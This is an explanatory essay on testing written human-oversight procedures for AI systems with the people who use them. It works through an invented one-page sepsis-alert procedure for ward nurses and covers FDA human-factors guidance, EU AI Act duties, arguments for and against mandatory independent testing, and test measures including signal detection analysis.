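# Independent usability testing of AI safety procedures with the people who oversee the systems

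## Overseers, their procedures and the ways to check them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output. They intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it, in order to reduce the risks of using the system to a sufficient degree. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign someone the role of overseer and train them for it, and having a person nearby is not enough.

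Overseers work in very different settings. A radiologist checks the regions that an AI tool has marked on a head scan and corrects the report when the tool is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a benefit officer who takes over a claim when an automated eligibility system encounters income records that conflict with what the claimant declared. A remote assistant in a control room helps a driverless car that has stopped in front of roadworks. An engineer supervises software agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code) and decides which of their actions to allow. Some of these people oversee a system that they also use for their own work, while others only watch.

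The developer, which the EU AI Act calls the provider, builds the system and writes its guidance. The deployer uses the system and employs or appoints the overseers. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg describes how the Act divides the work between them in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. The developer decides on the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or leaves them to the deployer, who then has to follow the instructions for use. The deployer has to pick overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In most cases, then, the overseer knows the developer only through its written guidance. The oversight procedure is that guidance, or the part of it that covers watching the system and intervening, and in the EU it falls under Articles 13 and 14 of the Act.

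A full procedure covers how to spot a failure, when to override an output, how to stop the system, whom to call when a problem exceeds the overseer's authority, and where to report it afterwards. Developers often write much less. The Coalition for Health AI, a US industry body, publishes a form for developers of medical AI, the *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024). It has headings for how to use the system, where not to use it and its known risks, and an e-mail address and telephone number for reporting an issue. The template that Gaube and colleagues propose goes further, with entries for decision thresholds, escalation and the authority to halt the system. In their radiology example, the radiologist overrides a single output. A clinical lead suspends the AI tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor.

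Whether a written oversight procedure works depends on how overseers use it, and the developer is rarely present to see that. Should a developer have to put the procedure through specialist review and a test with actual overseers before anyone relies on it? What would such a test measure? If the test's findings contradict the developer's judgement, how much weight should each carry?

### A one-page procedure for a sepsis alert

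Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment matters, so many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk from the electronic record and alerts the staff. Suppose that the developer of such a system has written this page for ward nurses:

1. When an alert appears, assess the patient and inform the responsible doctor.
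2. Disregard the alert if you have already assessed the patient for it.
3. Disregard the alert if the patient has already had an episode of sepsis during this stay.
4. Suspend the system if it produces an unusual number of false alerts.
5. Report the suspension to the system administrator.

The page is invented, but it resembles a real one. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for a sepsis model at Duke University. It includes warnings not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in an intensive care unit without further evaluation. They also write that the label's structure "requires rigorous testing and evaluation" and that nobody should adopt it straight away. Duke's innovation institute has since revised the label to fit US disclosure rules, in DIHI's *‘Model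 Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. Since January 2025, those rules have required the disclosure of 31 attributes for AI products that vendors of electronic health records distribute.

Every line of the invented page is clear to its author, who knows that a second alert comes from a fresh calculation on newer data. The nurse sees only the same icon as before. Step 2 is meant to save nurses from doing the same work twice, but a nurse who assessed the patient at two o'clock and gets a repeat at six can follow it exactly and miss that the patient has become worse in between. After a change of shift, it is also unclear whether "you" includes the colleague who has gone home. Repeats are common enough for this to matter. In one children's intensive care unit, *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* counted 895 automated alerts over one winter,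 54% of them repeats, and 925 the next winter, 51% of them repeats. Step 2 would have applied to about half of all alerts in that unit, though an AI system on an adult ward may behave differently.

Step 4 has other problems. A nurse sees the alerts for only a handful of patients and has no baseline for judging whether a number is unusual. It may also take hours for an alert to prove false. "Suspend" could mean muting one patient's alerts, switching off the ward's or switching off the hospital's, and the nurse may have no control that does any of these. Even a nurse who finds the right control may not use it. The EDPS points out that operators sometimes hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

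The University of Michigan paused the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system, in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university did this because nurses had said the system was alerting too often. The nurses noticed the problem and the university made the decision, whereas step 4 of the invented page leaves both to whoever is on shift. Even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources, according to the same study, and the page has no step for a nurse overwhelmed by correct alerts.

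Failures at step 5 are harder to notice. The nurse may not know who the system administrator is, or whether anyone answers at three in the morning. Existing habits could also send the report to the wrong place. *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), from the US hospital group Northern Light Health, instructs nurses to notify the provider, meaning the treating clinician, and to document this in a named field of the patient's record. That alert follows fixed rules and is not AI, but nurses who have learned the routine might well record a suspension in the patient's chart, where nobody responsible for the software will look. Whoever writes the page cannot copy a standard answer either, because the literature is inconsistent on who should receive an alert and what should trigger escalation, according to the review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical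 Data*.

A nurse who dismisses the six o'clock alert has made a use error, which is an action or omission by the user that leads to a result other than the one the developer intended or the user expected. The term does not imply that the nurse, who followed the instructions on the page, was at fault. Disregarding an alert is also a critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not done. Suspending the system is another, because suspending it by mistake removes warnings for every patient it covers.

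All of these failures are conjecture so far. Experienced nurses might read step 2 as the author meant it and have trouble with step 3, which looks fine here.

### Four kinds of check

The usual vocabulary for testing procedures with the people who follow them comes from medical devices. Much of it comes from *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers on how people will use their products. The FDA issued a revised edition in August 2026, which updated the definitions but left the core expectations unchanged, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) by Emergo by UL, a consultancy. The FDA counts instructions for use and training as part of a device's user interface, so its advice covers written procedures as well as buttons and screens. The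 advice applies to AI systems outside medicine only by analogy.

The check that takes the least effort is the developer's own read-through, in which the author's colleagues compare the procedure with what they know about the system. They can catch a wrong threshold, a menu that no longer exists or a missing limitation. They are unlikely to notice that "suspend" is ambiguous, because they know which control the author had in mind.

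In a human-factors review, specialists in human performance inspect the page without users present. According to the FDA, analysts can compare the design with established principles, or experts can draw on their own experience to predict where users will go wrong. A reviewer would probably ask for a figure in place of "unusual number" in step 4, and for a name and a night-time telephone number in step 5. Several reviewers are likely to find more problems than one. Review also suits situations that are too dangerous to stage. But the result depends on how well the expert can predict actual use, and an expert who has never worked a night shift on a medical ward may not think of the change of shift in step 2.

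In a usability test, representative users carry out realistic tasks while the test team records what they do and where they err. A test done during drafting is called formative, and its purpose is to find problems while they are still easy to fix. It can be informal. For example, a few nurses might work through a simulated shift with the draft page and a mock-up of the alert screen, and the team may interrupt them or ask them to think aloud. If one of them dismisses the repeat alert and explains that she had "already done that one", the developer has found a problem that nobody had predicted. The developer could then make repeat alerts show what has changed since the last one, instead of rewording the page. The FDA prefers changes in design to changes in wording, because written information works only if people remember it or look it up.

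A validation test comes last and uses the final version to show that the intended users can perform the critical tasks safely. The FDA wants it to cover every critical task under realistic conditions, with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If ward nurses decide about single alerts and clinical leads decide about suspension, the test needs at least 30 people. Participants may no longer think aloud, since nobody does so on a real ward. They have the page if it would be available in practice, but nobody tells them to read it. The test can therefore reveal that nurses never open the page, which a session built around the page is likely to miss. If a validation test reveals flaws that no formative test had looked for, the FDA treats it as a formative test, and the developer has to fix the flaws and test again.

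Some errors will survive all this. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all practicable changes to design, guidance and training.

The later of the four checks do not make the earlier ones unnecessary. A usability test shows whether people can follow a procedure, but it may not show whether the procedure is right. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that the developers of Duke's Sepsis Watch system did not train their model to detect sepsis in intensive care. The invented page leaves out this limit. Fifteen intensive care nurses could follow the page without error, and the test team would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Somebody who knows how the model was developed has to catch the omission, most likely in the read-through.

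### Independent participants, testers and judges

People who call for "independent" testing may mean that the participants, the people who run the test or the people who judge its results should be separate from the developer. A developer can adopt one of these three arrangements without the others.

Test participants should be independent of the developer, because its employees know the product and may not want to criticise it in front of colleagues. The FDA lets employees take part in formative tests, with a warning that their performance may mislead, and excludes them from validation tests except in rare cases where all users work for the manufacturer. The sample should also contain the range of attitudes found among real overseers, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses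 at a Romanian hospital in 2025 and sorted 26.8% of them into a group that tended to over-trust AI, 41.0% into a balanced group and 32.2% into one that resisted it. These are self-reported intentions from a single hospital, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, someone looking for a reason to disregard an alert will read an instruction that begins "disregard the alert if" differently from someone who is not. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. A volunteer who responds to every alert would not represent those staff.

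Testers may influence participants during the session. A facilitator who helped write a step in the procedure may nod when a participant reaches for the right control, or explain the step when the participant hesitates, so the error is never recorded. The FDA asks for impartial facilitators who take care not to steer participants, but it addresses its advice on running tests to manufacturers and does not require an outside firm. Scripts and video recordings might achieve much of what an outside team would. An outside team also knows less about the system and may overlook an error that a developer would recognise at once.

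Judging the results raises a separate problem because the developer has a stake in the outcome. Suppose that four of 15 nurses dismiss the repeat alert. Someone must decide whether this calls for a redesign and a delayed launch or is a residual risk that the hospital can accept. The developer has an interest in the second answer, however carefully it recruits nurses and runs sessions. For medical devices that need its clearance or approval, the FDA has a part in this decision. The manufacturer may run the test and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, but if serious use errors persist, it must show the FDA that reducing them further is impossible or impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

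## The arguments for and against a testing requirement

A developer can test its oversight procedure voluntarily. A requirement would bar anyone from relying on the procedure until specialists have reviewed it, overseers have tried it, or both. Nearly every argument for or against such a rule contains a claim about how people behave, so evidence could settle at least part of the dispute.

### What authors cannot see in their own text

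One argument starts from what the author knows:

1. People who know a system well cannot fully set that knowledge aside when they read instructions for it.
2. A reader who can fill a gap from memory is unlikely to notice the gap.
3. The developer's staff know the system well, and most overseers do not.
4. So the developer's own read-through will miss gaps that overseers later run into.

A researcher could test the first premise by asking the author of the sepsis page to mark the steps where nurses will go wrong, then watching nurses use the page and counting how many of their errors happened at those steps. Psychologists have run similar experiments on other kinds of instructions. If authors could predict most errors, the argument would be much weaker.

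Even if the premise holds, the argument may support something cheaper than a usability test. Someone from the developer's sales department does not know how the model calculates a repeat alert either, and could read the page in ten minutes. She would probably be confused by "suspend", but she would be less likely to think of the colleague who went home at the change of shift, because she has never worked through one. The argument supports a test with actual overseers only if people who do the job find serious gaps that other fresh readers miss. That is also an empirical question, which a researcher could check by giving the same draft to outsiders, specialist reviewers and nurses, and comparing what each group finds.

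### What developers stand to gain

A developer benefits from finding its own procedure adequate, since a serious fault can delay a launch. People tend to favour the answer that benefits them, often without noticing. If both claims are true, developers will judge their own procedures adequate too often, and somebody else should judge them.

Only the second claim is in real doubt. A company could check it by recording its test sessions and having its own staff and outside specialists separately rate each use error as acceptable or not. If the two groups gave similar ratings, the worry would be overstated.

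A delay loses developers money immediately and with certainty. They also lose if patients die or customers leave, but that harm may come two years later in someone else's hospital, and nobody may trace it to step 2. Hiring an outside firm does not fully solve the problem, because the developer chooses and pays the firm. Daniel Ho of Stanford University raised this at a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). He wanted external auditors to be open to audit themselves, and said that rules could standardise, among other things, how auditors are selected and funded.

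### Who takes the blame

The EDPS warns against using overseers as "convenient scapegoats" when an automated system fails. A written procedure can make scapegoating easier by assigning the overseer the job of catching certain errors. If the procedure is unworkable, the overseer cannot catch them, but after an accident an employer can still compare what the overseer did with what the procedure required, and find a lapse. An untested procedure can therefore shift blame from the developer to somebody who had little chance of preventing the harm. Gaube and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

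The same thing happens on a larger scale with consumer products. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that providers of commercial chat systems tell users that their systems can make mistakes and recommend checking the answers. Much of the overseer's role then falls to users, and nobody has trained them for it.

It is wrong to blame people for failing to do something they could not have done, but this is a moral premise that no experiment can settle. Whether employers and investigators actually do this is an empirical question. A researcher could give experienced investigators one of two accounts of an accident, identical except that the procedure was workable in only one, and compare how much blame they assign to the overseer.

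A test would give the overseer some protection from blame. If four of 15 nurses dismissed the repeat alert in a simulation, the record is good evidence in defense of a nurse who later does the same on a ward. But if all 15 managed the task, the hospital can argue that she must have been careless. The best answer is to record the test conditions as well, because success by 15 volunteers who each had one simulated patient and no telephone ringing is weak evidence against a nurse with eight patients at four in the morning.

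### Green's demand for evidence

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes a broader argument about human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. They assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests people cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them. The policies also make faulty algorithms look legitimate, since the agency and its vendor can both point to a human who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

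Green concludes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green suggests gathering the evidence through laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners.

The arguments here all depend on the premise that people oversee badly. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, describes the most basic test of this premise, which is to compare outcomes with and without human intervention. Walter wanted the EU AI Act, then still a draft, to make such tests mandatory for high-risk systems. He counts Green among those who would abandon human oversight, and objects that in one real-world study people overruled many erroneous recommendations. Their positions seem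 closer than Walter suggests, because Green would accept oversight supported by evidence.

It is less clear what should happen when oversight fails its test. Walter would have the law limit or prohibit the oversight, so that nobody relies on it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece written while the Act was a proposal, calls for randomised controlled trials and would bar a system in its current form if overseers cannot prevent its biases. Barring the system is stricter and probably safer, since prohibiting the oversight could leave a bad system running with nobody watching it.

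Green's evidence concerns people's decisions about algorithms and does not rule out that better-written instructions would have helped. A faulty procedure also has a milder remedy, since the developer can rewrite it and test again. But if nurses still cannot recognize an unusual number of false alerts after the third rewrite, the wording is probably not the problem, and the developer should take the task away from them. Working conditions also matter. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers who have a tight schedule and many cases to review. A laboratory test that gives each participant ten quiet minutes per case would not reproduce those conditions.

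*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation.

### Cost and speed

If the developer of the sepsis system tested 15 ward nurses and 15 clinical leads for two hours each, the sessions alone would take 60 hours of clinical staff time. Someone would also have to build the simulation and analyse the recordings, and people who can do this well are scarce. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford called cost a significant barrier to evaluation and said that how much one learns often depends on how much one invests. The objection is that a requirement would therefore cost more than it saves, and might drive out small developers. To estimate the savings, one would have to follow tested and untested procedures in use and compare the harm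 from use errors.

One reply is that a single test by the developer serves every hospital that buys the system, while without it each hospital has to discover an ambiguous step for itself while treating patients. Testing can also start with far fewer than 30 people, and an afternoon with a few nurses and a mock-up costs little. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind suggested at the workshop that evaluators could find cheaper proxies for expensive methods. Ho wanted evaluation to be a mandatory part of every development budget. Diane Staheli, then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported budgeting for it but added that the scope of an evaluation is hard to predict, so a small developer might not know what it was committing itself to.

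Speed is a harder problem. Gaube and colleagues list shorter cycles from development to deployment among the challenges for oversight. If a developer updates its model every month and a validation test takes three months, the model will have changed before the test is finished. The results will often still apply, but that has to be checked. An update that makes the sepsis model slightly more accurate leaves the nurse with the same icon and the same decision, while one that doubles the number of alerts changes the nurse's task. The developer could rerun a few of the test tasks after each kind of change and repeat the full test only if the errors change. Medical device regulators already have rules for when a modified device needs a new assessment.

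If changes to a system affect the overseer's decisions and come too fast for anyone to test the instructions, overseers have little chance of keeping up with the instructions either. The developer should then slow the changes that reach the overseer, even if the model itself keeps changing quickly.

### What a passed test can hide

Passing a test may make people overconfident in a procedure. If one overseer in 20 would make a particular error, there is a 46% chance that none of 15 participants will make it (0.95^15). The test may also miss the causes of oversight failures in practice. The EDPS describes a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A usability test away from the workplace would have shown that advisers could operate the override, but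 not that some managers pressed them not to use it.

A testing requirement would need a pass mark, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes how difficult it is to set a threshold for effective oversight when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A requirement may also push developers towards measuring whatever is easy. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society added that many companies do not publish the audit. These audits examine the tools and not the overseers' instructions, but a rule on oversight procedures could have the same problems.

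To find out whether a passed test makes overseers and managers less careful, a researcher could give hospital managers the same procedure with and without a statement that it had passed a test, and ask what further checks they would carry out. Even if the effect is real, untested procedures also give people false assurance. According to the EDPS, deployers and the people affected by a system tend to assume that its human overseers will catch any anomaly. The sensible remedy is to report who took part in the test, which version they used, what they did wrong and what the test did not cover, rather than only that the procedure passed.

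Testers who do not understand the system could also give false assurance, by staging only the failures that are easy to imagine. This is easy to check by having the developer's engineers list the system's known failures and counting how many the outside team staged. The engineers can then supply the missing ones, and the team remains largely independent as long as the engineers stay out of the sessions. Staheli recommended mixed teams of AI specialists, human-factors specialists, domain experts and end users. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop that domain experts often have no part in deciding what an evaluation measures, which makes the results misleading. An experienced ward nurse should therefore help define success before the test, as well as help try out the drafts.

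### Fixing the system instead

Some people would rather spend the money on improving the system than on improving its manual. Green argues that an agency should fix or drop a flawed algorithm rather than count on overrides to make up for its flaws. The EDPS likewise says that oversight should accompany fixes to a system's weaknesses, not substitute for them. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to notice, but many oncologists had neither the time nor the tools to challenge the system. The FDA also prefers changes in design to changes in wording.

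In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* supports this with the claim that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. Its example is an AI called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80%. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctor's errors are independent of DocBot's. Out of 100 patients, they will disagree about 26, and DocBot will be right about 18 of those. A doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on DocBot, she has to choose her overrides so that more than half of them are right. If she overrode it in six of the eight cases where she is right, and in only three of the other 18, accuracy would rise to 93%.

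The objection depends on the empirical claim that the same money prevents more harm if the developer spends it on the model than on the procedure. That may be true for a crude model but false for a good one whose alerts nurses dismiss. DocBot's safety depends on whether doctors can apply the override rule, and work on the model won't show whether they can. A usability test also often tests the system itself, as with the repeat alert, where the better remedy was to change the screen.

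### Checklists and tests

A regulator that wants evidence of effective oversight could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop control, the procedure names a contact, and the overseers received training. Checklists are quick and cheap, and inspectors can apply the same one to many systems. But the invented sepsis page would score fairly well, because it includes steps for suspending the system and for reporting. The checklist would not reveal that the nurse can find neither the control nor the administrator.

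*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes an equivalent argument about AI agents. A user who approves only an agent's general plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action, while an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Both systems have an approval step, so checking that one exists would not reveal either problem. An evaluation should instead measure whether people detect the error, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental effort it takes, and whether the situation recovers.

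Usability testing takes time and money, and the result depends heavily on the setting. A test with experienced nurses on a well-staffed ward is a poor guide to how agency staff would perform on a short-staffed one, so a regulator cannot compare developers as easily as it can with a checklist.

Checklists and usability tests work better together. A checklist can identify procedures that lack something essential, such as a means of stopping the system, before anyone pays for a test. Testers can then concentrate on the critical tasks, where the existence of a control is very little evidence that people can use it. A deployer could also use a short checklist to see whether its own staffing and equipment match those in the developer's test.

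How often to repeat the test remains an open question. An annual test wastes money if the system has not changed, and if it has, the test may come 11 months too late. Retesting after every release is impractical for developers who release often. Retesting after important changes makes more sense, but someone has to define "important", and a model's performance can drift without a new release when the patients change. The deployer would then have to watch for signs of drift, such as a sudden rise in dismissed alerts.

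### Matching the check to the risk

Few people would demand a validation test for every page of instructions. Ho told the National Academies workshop that organisations should match their spending on evaluation to the risk of the tool. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described ranking risks by multiplying how undesirable an event is by how probable it is. The developer of an untested oversight procedure cannot yet do this calculation because it does not know how often overseers will make mistakes. It is therefore safer to decide which procedures to test mainly by how bad the harm from a mistake would be, how quickly it would follow and whether anyone else could still prevent it.

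By that standard, the remote assistant for a driverless car needs a procedure that has passed a full test with remote assistants, because a wrong instruction can injure someone within seconds and no colleague will check it. The same goes for an engineer who decides whether a software agent may change a hospital's live systems. If the agent works on a disposable copy, a human-factors review is probably enough. A benefit officer has more time, but a wrongly refused claim can leave a family unable to pay rent, and the family may not know how to appeal. The steps for taking over a disputed claim should therefore be tested, while a review is enough for the steps on recording the reason. For a tool that suggests headings for internal memos, it is enough for the developer to read through the procedure.

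A single procedure can need more than one kind of check. On the sepsis page, the two critical tasks, dismissing an alert and suspending the system, need a full test. A reviewer could find most of the faults in the reporting step, but somebody should also call the night-time number at 3 a.m. to see who answers.

Someone also has to decide which tasks are critical. If the developer does this alone, its interest in an early launch can influence the list as easily as it can influence a test result. Nurses and other overseers should see the list before testing starts, because they are more likely to know what happens on a ward when an alert goes missing.

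## What a test with overseers measures

Suppose the developer of the sepsis system has run a few formative sessions with nurses and rewritten its page. A repeat alert now shows what has changed since the last one, and if anything has, the nurse has to see the patient again. A nurse who thinks the system is failing calls a number staffed day and night. The clinical lead on duty then decides whether to suspend the alerts, either for one ward or for the whole hospital. The system still does not work for patients who have already had sepsis during their stay. The developer considers the page and the screens finished and wants to know whether overseers can use them to carry out the critical tasks.

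The FDA's human-factors guidance offers a method for testing safety procedures with overseers. It is not legally binding. The FDA wrote it for medical devices such as glucose meters and infusion pumps, so parts of it need adapting for AI.

### Preparing the test

The test team starts by breaking the work into tasks. For a hand-held blood glucose meter, the FDA lists seven, from putting the test strip into the meter to deciding what to do about the result. In the sepsis procedure, the nurse notices the alert, reads what has changed, assesses the patient, informs the doctor and records what she did. The clinical lead takes the call, judges whether the system is failing, chooses what to suspend and confirms the choice. The lead also has to tell the wards and arrange manual checks until the alerts return, but the written procedure includes neither duty. The team may notice this gap only because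 it had to list the tasks.

For each task, the team asks what could go wrong, under what circumstances and with what harm. It can work forwards from the task, asking what happens if the nurse reads the wrong patient's name, or backwards from a disaster. If a patient with sepsis went untreated all night, perhaps the alert never appeared, the nurse dismissed it, the doctor did not get the message, or someone had suspended the system and the night shift did not know. The FDA recommends both methods but warns that use errors often surprise the analysts, so the test also has to catch errors that nobody listed.

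As the FDA advises, the team then identifies the critical tasks by the severity of the possible harm and defines success for each task before the test. For example, it might require the nurse to reach the bedside within ten minutes of an alert. If the team sets the limit after the test, it may well choose one that lets a nurse who took 14 minutes pass.

The 15 ward nurses and 15 clinical leads have to represent their groups. Fifteen nurses from one day shift on one ward would be a poor sample, because the team also needs night staff, agency nurses who see the system twice a month, and people who qualified last year. For the FDA, participants should normally live in the United States, because differences in clinical practice, units of measurement and language elsewhere can affect the results in either direction. A developer that tests its page in Dutch has the same problem when a hospital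 in Portugal buys the system.

Participants then learn the system as they would at work. If the hospital shows its nurses a ten-minute video, the nurses in the test watch it too. If agency staff normally get no training, the agency nurses in the test get none. The FDA considers a validation test invalid if the participants' training differed from that of actual users. It also wants time to pass between the training and the test, because people forget. An hour's lunch break is enough in some cases, while others need a day or more.

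A one-day gap between training and testing seems reasonable for a nurse who responds to alerts every week. But a clinical lead may go a year between the training and the first real suspension, so managing the task the next morning is little evidence that the lead could do it when needed. A gap of several weeks would be more realistic, though more expensive because some participants will not come back.

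### Running the session

The session should resemble a shift. If a real ward is dim, noisy and full of interruptions, the simulated one should be too. Each nurse looks after several patients, played by actors or mannequins, and has a telephone that rings. Most of what happens should be routine, because participants who meet only emergencies soon treat every alert as a trap. Among the routine events, the team hides a few that test the critical tasks:

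- A repeat alert appears for a patient who has become worse since the first one.
- A patient is visibly deteriorating while the system shows a low risk.
- The feed from the laboratory has stopped, so the system calculates every risk from yesterday's blood results.
- A nurse calls the clinical lead at night about false alerts on two wards, only one of which has a fault.

A laboratory feed might fail once in several years. The FDA still wants tests to include rare scenarios if an error in them could cause serious harm, though it acknowledges that these scenarios are hard to identify. Developers can look for them in customer complaints and public databases of device incidents, and can ask their own training and sales staff which ones they remember.

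The number of attempts each person gets should also reflect real use. For a defibrillator that members of the public use in an emergency, the FDA accepts only one session per person, since people don't get to practice before a real emergency. Suspending the sepsis system is similar, so the test should count only the lead's first attempt. Nurses respond to alerts routinely, so they should do so repeatedly in the test.

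During the session, nobody asks participants to think aloud or reminds them to read the page. When the lead calls the help line, the person who answers should sit in another room and give no more guidance than a real help desk would.

Some knowledge does not show in behaviour. A nurse may respond correctly to every alert and still wrongly believe that the system monitors patients who have already had sepsis. The team therefore asks her afterwards, in a neutral, open question, what she would conclude if such a patient triggered no alert. The correct answer is "nothing". Asking "Do you know that the system does not cover these patients?" would be useless, because the question contains the answer.

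The test ends with an interview, which starts with the system in general and then covers each error or difficulty the observers saw. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of how this helps. Three participants start to flush the tubing of an infusion pump before disconnecting it from the patient, and the observers cannot tell why. In the interviews, all three say the options on the screen confused them, as do two participants who made no error. The manufacturer changes the screen, and when it repeats the test, nobody makes the error or reports any confusion. Without the interviews, the manufacturer would have missed the two who were confused but made no error, and might have fixed the wrong thing.

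The root cause of an error can lie outside the person who made it. In another of the FDA's examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. The first remedy on the FDA's list is to reduce the false alarms. A nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert after six false ones has the same problem.

Sometimes the test itself causes the error. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a participant does not check an expiry date because he does not expect a test to contain expired parts. A team may set such an error aside as an artefact. If the team often explains errors this way, the simulation was probably too unlike real work, and the team should make it more realistic and test again.

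### Seven measures

The table shows what the team would record in the sepsis test.

| Measure | What the team records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the participant reaches the result defined beforehand | The lead suspends the alerts on the faulty ward and nowhere else |
| Use errors | Wrong or missing actions, including unexpected ones | A nurse dismisses a repeat alert without reading what has changed |
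| Close calls | Errors or difficulties that the participant puts right before they cause harm | The lead selects the whole hospital, notices and goes back |
| Time | How long a task takes, if delay causes harm | Minutes from the alert to the bedside |
| Comprehension | Answers to open questions | What a nurse concludes when a patient who has had sepsis triggers no alert |
| Detection of faulty outputs | Share of faulty outputs that the participant rejects | A nurse examines a deteriorating patient whom the system rates as low risk |
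| Needless overrides | Share of sound outputs that the participant rejects | A nurse dismisses a correct alert as false |

The report should include close calls, which are easy to leave out because the task ended well. A lead who nearly switched off the alerts for a whole hospital during the test might not catch the mistake at the end of a 12-hour shift. The FDA counts time as a measure of success only if speed matters clinically, so the team should time the walk to the bedside and ignore how long the nurse spends on the record.

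The most important things to measure in oversight of AI are whether overseers detect faulty outputs and whether they override outputs needlessly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time. Researchers check whether the overseers notice problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right ones.

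A questionnaire about satisfaction or confidence cannot replace a usability test, although it would be much cheaper. A nurse who has misread an instruction does not know it, so she may feel just as confident as a colleague who read it correctly. The FDA notes that a participant can make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints, so it uses interviews to supplement observation, never to replace it. More often, it says, a participant makes no error on the critical tasks but points out something confusing that could have caused one. Participants' opinions can therefore reveal further problems, but they are not grounds for dismissing one that was observed.

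The EU AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system, a requirement that Langer and colleagues consider hard to measure. Knowing about this bias doesn't ensure that overseers avoid it. A nurse could define automation bias correctly and still accept a wrong risk score. Confidence is still worth recording alongside performance, because someone who is wrong but certain is unlikely to ask a colleague.

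### Telling faulty outputs from sound ones

A test needs to count the good outputs that an overseer rejects as well as the faults she catches, because someone who rejected every output would catch every fault and make the system useless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how ready she is to give one of the two answers. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied it to inaccurate and unfair AI outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024).

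Suppose a nurse reviews 200 written cases in which the system rated the patient as low risk. In 40 of them, the rating is wrong because the patient is developing sepsis. The nurse can accept a rating or reject it and examine the patient. She rejects 24 of the 40 wrong ratings, a hit rate of 0.60. She also rejects 16 of the 160 correct ratings, a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

The theory assumes that every case gives her some amount of evidence that the rating is wrong. Faulty ratings give more of it on average, but the amount varies from case to case. Two bell curves of equal width, one for faulty ratings and one for sound ones, describe this variation. The curves overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly, and she rejects a rating when the evidence exceeds whatever cut-off she has adopted. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). The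 distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between the centres is the criterion, c. Both follow from her two rates:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

c = −½ × [z(0.60) + z(0.10)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, where z(0.50) is zero.

If d′ were zero, the nurse would be guessing. At 1.53, she would pick out the faulty rating about 86% of the time when given one faulty and one sound rating side by side. The positive c means she leans towards accepting ratings. With the same d′ and no lean, she would catch 31 of the 40 faulty ratings and needlessly examine 35 of the other 160 patients.

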